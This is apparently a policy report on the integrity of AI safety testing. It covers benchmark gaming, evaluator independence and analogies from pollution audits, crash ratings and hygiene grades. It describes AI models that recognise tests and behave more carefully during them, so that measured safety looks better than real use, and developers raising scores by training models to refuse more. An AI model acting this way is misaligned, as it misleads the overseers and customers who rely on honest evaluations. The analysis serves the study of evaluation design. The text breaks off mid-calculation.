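A chatbot safety test can also leave out dangers, just as the SUVs' test left out the passenger side. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely supported benchmark that sends a chatbot one message at a time and grades its reply. The paper acknowledged that this method misses dangers that emerge over a longer conversation. A developer could train a model to refuse alarming first messages, earn a good grade, and still sell a chatbot that a patient user can talk into helping with harmful requests. As with the SUVs, the improvement on what was tested would be real,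 and the grade would mislead only people who thought it covered more.

In the best-known case of a developer entering a different version from the one it released, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge the answers, and added the version that the public could download. The word "Experimental" had given some warning, and Arena said the problem was how Meta had interpreted Arena's policy. Still, a reader who picked Llama 4 for its rating would have received a different model from the one that was rated.

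Models that recognise tests come closest to the Volkswagen case, except that nobody has to write software to detect the test. A model learns from its training what tests look like, and may behave more carefully when a situation seems artificial. In the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, some models concluded that they were being tested. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that when it replayed a cybersecurity scenario, newer Claude models said they were being tested more often than older ones did.

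If each new model is better at recognising tests, models can look safer from one generation to the next even if their ordinary behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model breaks its rules 4% of the time when it believes a situation is real, but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of 2.2%. If its successor behaves identically but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.3%. Customers would see the measured rate fall by about two-fifths, although the model would behave no better when they used it.

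Counting how often models mention a test measures the problem imperfectly, because a model might recognise a test without saying so, or say so and behave as it otherwise would. Discarding every test that a model mentions does not solve this, because it may have silently recognised many of the rest. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic tried to do with Petri 2.0, but this takes work, and the next generation of models may recognise scenarios that the current one does not.

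### Hidden questions and practice tests at MLCommons

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes academics and companies of various sizes, has written some of the most detailed rules against these practices. It runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues introduced. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and bad medical advice, and grades each chatbot from "poor" to "excellent".

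According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. Developers can use AILuminate in four ways.

| Version of the test | Prompts | Who judges the answers | May the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
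| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

Memorising safe answers to the practice prompts helps a model little on new questions. But *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that MLCommons draws the practice and official prompts from the same pool. A developer can therefore still train its model on the style of the official test. The online practice test also uses the official evaluator, which could help a developer learn what kinds of answer the evaluator tends to accept. MLCommons reasonably wants developers to use practice to find and fix problems, but they can also use it to prepare for the test.

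Secret questions have other drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, and the grading errors in the 2025 exercise show that such mistakes matter. The questions also do not always stay secret. Testers send them to the model through an API or a hosting service, so the developer or its host could keep the prompts, as either company could have done in the 2025 exercise.

MLCommons regularly updates its prompts, which makes old leaks less useful. Replacing prompts costs money, though, and means customers cannot directly compare new scores with earlier ones. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare results only from the same version and language.

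Testers also sometimes have to change how they calculate a score. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's measure of "steerability" looked only at whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An error-prone model therefore had many chances to score, while a model that needed no correction got no credit for its accuracy. Arena changed the formula and promised to recalculate past scores, which makes old and new scores comparable as long as the tester still has the original data.

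### Limits on entries and compulsory publication

Singh and colleagues suggested that Arena let each developer test at most three variants at a time. With 10 points of noise, the average gain from independent entries would fall from 20.0 points to 8.5. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. To work, the limit would have to cover all the variants tested for one release, and the tester would need a way to decide which variants belong together. A strict limit also takes useful feedback away from developers that want to improve their models honestly.

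MLCommons reduces the effect of luck in its speed tests by requiring repeated runs. According to *MLPerf Training*, each result is the average of several runs, excluding the fastest and the slowest. If a system reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference version normally needs, MLCommons adjusts the result so that a lucky run doesn't count as faster hardware. Some noise remains, roughly 2.5% either way for image tasks and 5% for others. Safety testers could average repeated tests of one finished model in the same way. Repetition would be expensive for long agent tasks, and would not show how many other versions the developer had tried and discarded.

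To deal with discarded versions, a tester has to publish every run. MLPerf does not do this. Under a 2024 copy of MLCommons' submission rules, all the companies in a round receive a summary of one another's results on the day they submit. They can withdraw some or all of their own results until 19 days later, shortly before publication. A company can therefore learn that a rival has beaten it and withdraw before the results become public. If MLCommons banned such withdrawals, the published results would be more complete, but companies that feared losing might not enter.

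MLCommons bars companies from publishing practice scores from AILuminate, so a developer may not run the practice test ten times and advertise the best grade. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let companies publish MLPerf results that they never submitted for review, but only if they call them unverified. MLCommons ties these rules to the use of its trademarks, which gives it some leverage over companies that would rather ignore them. Even with these rules, the public does not know how often a developer practised before its official test.

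MLCommons has tried to give developers less control over which of their models AILuminate tests. For the first official release, it picked the companies of greatest public interest and worked with each to choose one advanced model and one cheaper one, although sponsors could also ask to be included. MLCommons later announced a policy that aims to cover as many models on the market as possible, after giving their developers notice and a practice test. Notice is fair to developers, but it also gives them time to tune a model to the test.

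In MLPerf, rivals help catch tricks that a small staff might miss, because they have the skill and the motive to look closely. Every company in a round must review at least one other entry, can inspect all the code, and must identify the offending lines when it objects. The companies also vote on disputes, including those over their own entries, and keep the discussions confidential. Frontier developers would find such a review harder to accept, because it would show competitors how they trained their models.

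### Testing the product that customers receive

MLPerf's rules directly address the problem that Llama 4 raised. A company may enter a "preview" system that is not yet on sale, but must resubmit it as an available product in the next round or the first round after 140 days, whichever is later. If the product does not perform at least as well, allowing for noise, MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid. The company can still get several months of publicity from a result that it later loses, although the result is publicly labeled "preview" during that time.

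Arena now requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules take little effort, but they depend on someone noticing a difference, which is hard when a company can change a hosted model without changing its name.

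A tester would be more likely to catch a substitution if it bought access as an ordinary customer and repeated the test at random times. But it would have to pay for each repetition, and a developer may update a model several times a year. To address this, MLCommons requires companies that quote an AILuminate grade to name the system and give the date they retrieved the result. Customers can then see how old the grade is, but not whether the model has since changed.

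Even a surprise retest would not catch a model that recognises the questions as a test. Regulators exposed Volkswagen because its cars behaved differently on the road than in tests, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a record of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Embedded evaluators can compare such records with test results, as Apollo Research plans to do with OpenAI's monitoring data. Testers who have only the finished model cannot make this comparison, so they lack the clearest evidence that a good score does not carry over to real use.

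## Who chooses and pays the tester

A tester may have reason to play down problems it finds if the company under test chose it, pays it or can deny it future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind California's new laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026).

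### Why a tester might be lenient

Suppose a tester expects to earn $1 million from one developer and $5 million from its other clients. If it publishes an unwelcome report, it has a 40% chance of losing that developer's business. If it publishes a lenient one, there is a 5% chance that it will be exposed, which would drive away all its other clients.

| Situation | Expected loss from an honest report | Expected loss from a lenient report |
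|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses among a few testers | 40% of $1 million = $400,000 | 5% of $5 million = $250,000 |
| More testers compete for the work | 80% of $1 million = $800,000 | 5% of $2 million = $100,000 |
| Someone else assigns the tester | $0 | 5% of $5 million = $250,000 |
| The developer chooses, but others often recheck the results | 40% of $1 million = $400,000 | 20% of $5 million = $1 million |

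The tester benefits from leniency in the first two cases and from honesty in the last two. Competition between testers makes leniency more tempting here because the developer can switch more easily and the tester has less other business to protect. It could also discourage leniency if rival testers exposed a lenient one or offered its disappointed clients a better alternative.

A nonprofit that charges no fee can face the same choice, because it may need access to the developer's next model to continue its work.

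### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these incentives matter comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

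These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% did in independent checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

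The trial covered 473 plants in and around two cities during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which each plant was assigned an auditor at random and the auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

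Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the influence of the most extreme readings is limited. The share of plants' readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because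 the worst polluters made the largest cuts and many of them still exceeded the limit.

Those plants had good reason to act on an honest report. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for severe violations, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. A developer that receives a bad report from a voluntary AI tester faces no comparable penalty.

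Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and rechecking together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonuses worked, since auditors' reported pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed then. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, paying auditors from a central pool would do little if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might therefore not produce the same results.

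### Competition between testers

Car owners in New York State choose where to have their vehicle's emissions tested, and the state fixes the price, so stations cannot compete on price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station could also lose their repair business.

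Each additional rival station within a fifth of a mile was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only about 7% of cars failed, that increase meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. New stations responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did.

The study was observational, and the researchers could not retest the cars. But they found no such leniency at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. The effect was also larger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Both patterns are hard to explain if the cars near competing stations were just cleaner.

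Credit-rating agencies have a more direct conflict of interest, because a company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, gained ground on Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew at different rates in different industries, so Becker and Milbourn could separate the effects of its growth from general trends.

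Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to bond prices and predicted default less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade". When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

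Becker and Milbourn doubted that companies had caused this by shopping for the best rating, since Moody's and S&P rated almost all these bonds whether or not the company paid. They thought it more likely that the agencies had less future profit to protect, so they took less care of their reputations.

Other economists dispute part of this account. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, examined the same rise of Fitch and found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflates credit ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence from Gujarat that an auditor's incentives affect its reports.

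### When reputation keeps testers honest

Testers can make a strong argument that leniency would hurt them, because nobody will value their reports if they are known to be lenient. Moody's and S&P both said that reputation mattered most to their business. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at these two agencies. They also cite a case in which competition made ratings more informative, when S&P began rating insurance companies alongside the established agency, A.M. Best.

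Regulators can discourage rating agencies from inflating ratings to win business. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that regulatory pressure weakened any such tendency. It also found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

Reputation works best when people can soon tell whether a tester was right. Competition appears to improve stock analysts' work, for example. Their forecasts are short-term, and the investors who use their advice pay for it indirectly. A bond, by contrast, may not mature for 20 years after an agency first rates it.

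AI evaluations vary in the same way. Customers will find out within weeks of a model's release if a tester exaggerated how well it writes software. But if a tester wrongly concludes that a model is unlikely to evade its developer's control, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, and a single escape would not show whether the tester had been careless or unlucky. Reputation therefore protects the public less where the possible harm is greatest.

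### Who funds and selects AI evaluators

METR accepts no funding from frontier developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). It relies on donations, although it says OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models and computing credits. A developer therefore cannot punish METR by withholding payment, but can still refuse it access. METR described this pressure when it admitted protecting its relations with the companies in its 2026 pilot.

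OpenAI offers its outside assessors payment, computing credits or both, and some decline the money. It says payment never depends on the results, but an assessor can still expect a better chance of being rehired if the company likes its work. The Gujarat auditors had the same incentive even when no one explicitly paid them for a false reading.

Some testers have closer commercial ties to developers. Goodfire, a private company, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in it in 2025. That investment could as easily make Goodfire seem too harsh as too lenient. Arena sells evaluation services to developers and also ranks their models publicly.

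CAISI and UK AISI are publicly funded, so their budgets depend on politicians, and a developer cannot reduce them by switching to another tester. CAISI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but its informal reporting to the White House has raised doubts about that independence. The article gives the centre's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

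Each developer has a large say in who tests its unreleased models. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors and approved their tasks. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors themselves, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. California's new laws set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. A registry can exclude unqualified testers, but certification did not prevent the failure in Gujarat, where all the auditors were certified.

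AI testing could borrow more of the trial's design. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could randomly assign evaluators from an approved list and pay others to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult while few organisations can do the most demanding work, and a developer might reasonably object to giving secrets to a team it had no part in choosing. Rechecking is easier to introduce because a second evaluator can rerun a sample of automated tests on the same version of a model, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat had to measure emissions that changed from day to day.

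### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A dispute over a mathematics test showed how a developer's money can damage trust in a result even without evidence of cheating. In November 2024 Epoch AI, an American research institute, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that it had commissioned from mathematicians and mostly kept private. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that an early version of o3 had solved about 25%.

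Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day. Several of the mathematicians who wrote its problems said they had not known about the support when they wrote them. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the institute should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch planned to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check the company's results independently.

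The verbal promise was weak protection because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept it. OpenAI could also have used the problems without training on them, for instance to decide which version of a model to develop further. The set with withheld solutions was a better safeguard, but Epoch was still preparing it when OpenAI announced its score.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, less than half the figure OpenAI had announced in December. The released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch published a much lower score than its funder had, which is some evidence that the funding had not made it lenient. Readers in December did not have this evidence, and they learned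 of the funding only on the day of the announcement.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026, soon after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators, researchers and heads of testing organisations published an open letter on the subject. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions that such work requires. By October it had more than 200 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table compares the conditions with practice at the two developers that have since announced embedded programmes.

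| Condition | Practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control, no owner among frontier developers, no other significant business with them, and no payment that depends on findings | METR takes no money from frontier developers; Anthropic has invested in Goodfire; both developers can redact reports |
| Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements | OpenAI has four, with separate tasks; Anthropic has given employee-like access only to METR |
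| Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the board | METR, Apollo and Transluce have published their main terms; an OpenAI board committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public will not |
| Developers cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have secure funding | Neither developer has announced a fund outside its control, and either can end its programme |
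| Access matches that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | METR comes close at Anthropic; OpenAI's assessors have narrower access |

Anthropic meets the condition on access more fully, and OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators. But OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different questions, so they will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence. Two teams examining the same claim would check each other better.

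Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, criticised the access it offers auditors. In an X post quoted by NPR, he said that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". His dismissal gives him a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support his description.

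The condition on retaliation is the furthest from current practice. The letter calls for protection against vindictive lawsuits and for funding that continues after an evaluator embarrasses a developer. A central pool like Gujarat's could provide the money, but it would not stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access. The evaluator would also need a contract or a law that protected that access.

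Several signatories run organisations that would gain from better access and more secure funding, so the letter partly states their own interests. They also have little bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, but two months later Transluce accepted OpenAI's limits on what it could publish. Transluce may have reasonably judged that limited access was better than none. An evaluator that refused such terms would risk losing the work to one that accepted them, as strict inspection stations in New York risked losing customers to lenient ones.

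### Ties to effective altruism

Other critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs than about developers' money. Curi reports that some have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its supporters have funded and staffed much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. These critics have reason to fear that evaluators will exaggerate danger, while critics of developers' money would expect evaluators to understate it.

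Some outside evaluators have personal ties to AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR began as part of a research centre that Christiano founded, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think that existing evaluators in general are too close to the leading developers.

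A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. That addresses the concern about the investigation, but not the one about METR's later work at OpenAI. The usual remedy there would be to keep the investigator off that work. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right that excluding everyone with such ties would leave too few people who understand the systems.

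In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR endorsed the company's low estimate of catastrophic risk but also suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. This combination does not fit neatly with the suspicion that an evaluator is determined to raise the alarm, or that it is determined to please the developer.

Companies outside this community could do some of the work. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and neglect issues such as how often models write insecure software. Booz Allen would have different sympathies, but also a commercial interest in winning more contracts. It would be most useful as a second tester, repeating part of METR's work and reporting where the results differed, since a recheck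 can expose exaggeration as well as leniency. It would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

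## Whether published results make developers improve safety

Shared testing can lead developers to compete on safety only if four things happen. A tester has to publish results that people can compare across developers, and people whose choices affect the developers have to see them. A developer that scores badly then has to lose something it values, such as sales or reputation. Finally, the developer has to respond in a way that makes its product safer, because some ways of raising a score do not. Car crash ratings and restaurant hygiene grades have existed long enough for researchers to examine most of these steps. The evidence on AI is newer and much more limited.

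### Crash ratings in Europe

In the mid-1990s European law required only one full-scale crash test, in which a car hit a rigid block head-on, and it measured only how far the steering column moved towards the driver. In 1996 British and Swedish government bodies, an international motoring federation and a consumer-testing group founded the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) to run tougher tests and publish the results as star ratings. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) tell its history in *The European New Car Assessment Programme*. Some of them work for Euro NCAP and others for its members, so their account is sympathetic.

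Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The results put off so many buyers that Rover soon withdrew its 100 model from sale, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. Manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that nobody could make a four-star car, according to the AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months after the first results.

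The European Commission describes manufacturers as "initially very hostile" but notes that several later put their star ratings in advertisements. They also began sponsoring tests of their own cars. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars for protecting its occupants. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, told What Car? that manufacturers then started competing for five-star ratings.

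New European rules on frontal and side impacts also took effect in October 1998. They were based on the same research as Euro NCAP's tests, so manufacturers would have had to strengthen their cars even without the ratings. But manufacturers made improvements that went beyond those rules. The Laguna earned its fifth star partly through an optional test in which the side of the car hits a pole, which rewards airbags that protect the head. Nobody in Europe was developing a suitable pole test, so Euro NCAP adapted an American one. Euro NCAP also began giving points for seat-belt reminders that grow more insistent if the driver ignores them. It reported the first such reminder in November 2002, and by 2004 they were becoming common.

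Manufacturers did far less to protect pedestrians. None of the first seven cars scored more than two points for pedestrian protection, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Progress was so slow by 2002 that Euro NCAP revised the test to encourage manufacturers, with moderate success. The European Commission later reported that only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and that fewer than 7% had earned three.

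Both ratings came from the same tester and reached the same buyers, so the most likely explanation is that people pay more readily for their own safety than for a stranger's. More advanced pedestrian protection stayed uncommon until 2009, when the European Union adopted a new regulation and Euro NCAP merged its separate ratings into one. Under the merged rating, a car that did badly in any one area could no longer earn five stars, so a manufacturer that wanted to advertise five stars had to protect pedestrians too.

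Euro NCAP also changed the rating because, by 2007, so many cars had five stars for adult protection that buyers learned little from the stars, and the press was losing interest. A tester that succeeds in raising standards has to keep making its test harder so that buyers can still tell the best products from the rest.

### Crash ratings and real injuries

In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) checked the ratings against Swedish police reports of two-car crashes from 1994 to early 2000. Comparing the two drivers in the same crash roughly controlled for how violent it was. For each star rating, they divided the number of crashes that killed or severely injured the driver of the rated car by the number that killed or severely injured the other driver. A ratio below one means that drivers of the rated cars were killed or severely injured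 less often than the drivers they collided with.

| Rating | Crashes that killed or severely injured the rated car's driver | Crashes that killed or severely injured the other driver | Ratio | Ratio after removing the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 754 | 816 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 135 | 146 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 127 | 208 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 31 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

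Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Part of that advantage came from weight, since the three-star cars were on average 190 kilograms heavier than the two-star cars. In a collision, the heavier car protects its own driver but increases the risk to the other. After adjustment for weight, the risk in four-star cars was about 21% lower than in two-star cars. The four-star figure is based on only 59 crashes, and the study found no clear benefit for minor injuries.

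Still, on average the stars did reflect real differences in safety. This doesn't prove that the ratings caused those differences, because a company that already cared about safety would also tend to do well in the tests. Lie worked for the Swedish road authority, one of Euro NCAP's founders, but he and Tingvall still warned that a car designed entirely for the test might not do well on the road.

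Car crash tests show how developers could fix only the hazards that a test detects. A crash dummy's knees always hit the same small areas below the dashboard, so manufacturers generally kept those areas free of hazards. Real people's knees can hit almost any part within reach, and manufacturers often left hard structures outside the tested areas, especially around the steering column. Euro NCAP therefore inspects the whole area and deducts points for hazards that its dummies would miss.

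### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection letter grades in the window. Inspectors began issuing the grade cards in January 1998, although each city in the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display them.

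*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Customers could see a simple, comparable result when choosing where to eat, and restaurants that scored badly lost revenue.

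Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might simply have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. They looked at hospital admissions for illnesses people usually catch from food, and found these had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The result made Los Angeles the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

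*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputed the finding on illness. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had begun to fall after a peak in 1994, well before the grades were introduced. Southern California had just had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Admissions were bound to fall as it ended, and they fell much less in northern California, which the outbreak had not reached.

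Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading rules. If the cards had caused the fall, the method should have found no effect there, but it found almost the same one. A later replication, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), put the apparent fall at roughly a quarter in both places. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected a restrictive assumption in the original model, the effect disappeared.

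Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed in their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho find this unlikely, and their case is stronger. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so the effect should have built up slowly and appeared there first. Instead, the apparent effect came in the first quarter of 1998 and was equally large across a region of 55,000 square miles. The outbreak also had a well-documented source in the region's food supply, apparently a single large egg ranch, and the state tightened egg safety in response.

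Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. Restaurants had a financial reason to get better grades, and did, but there is no good evidence that fewer people became ill as a result. The grade cards may have improved kitchens in ways that hospital records are too crude to show. Inspectors may also have raised some restaurants' scores to give them a higher grade. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, argues that letter grades create strong incentives to manipulate scores just below a threshold, where a single point can change the grade.

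Ho and colleagues also mention a study of report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can improve its record by turning away the sickest people, and an AI developer can do something similar by training its model to refuse more questions. OpenAI's tests of Claude in 2025 showed that frequent refusals can reduce the number of false statements without making the answers more reliable.

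### Published safety results for AI models

Car buyers could compare seven models from the first day of Euro NCAP's ratings, but AI customers can rarely compare models using results from a common tester. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them into 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a result. Readers could compare the developer's own result with an outsider's for only 180 pairs, fewer than one in 250. Even for those pairs, developers gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and outside testers gave about a sixth of them. These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, not only safety tests.

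Many developers publish no safety results to compare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the other models privately, but customers choosing between models would not know.

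*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will identify and respond to dangerous abilities. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. If developers were competing to have the best framework, they would presumably copy what their rivals had already published. Some practices may be expensive, and the frameworks are still fairly new, but a gap this large suggests that a low score does a developer little harm.

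In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute noted that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the companies may have been responding to the law more than to their ratings. The 1998 rules create the same difficulty in judging Euro NCAP's effect. But the same month, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

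### How developers respond to outside findings

The most direct evidence on AI developers' behaviour comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by four researchers led by Stephen Casper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

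Most of these findings gave developers nothing to fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a public response that was specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company said it had acted because of the finding.

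Casper and his colleagues found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86.0%. They documented policymakers making some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study measures what companies have said in public, so it misses any fix a company doesn't announce, perhaps to avoid bad publicity or telling attackers where to look. A company may also announce an improvement without crediting the outsider, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 after Anthropic's tests, and the study does not count that as a response.

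The possible effect of these hidden fixes is easy to calculate. Developers publicly fixed 25 of the 179 problems. If they also fixed a share *s* of the other 154 without saying so, the share of problems fixed in total is

(25 + 154*s*) / 179

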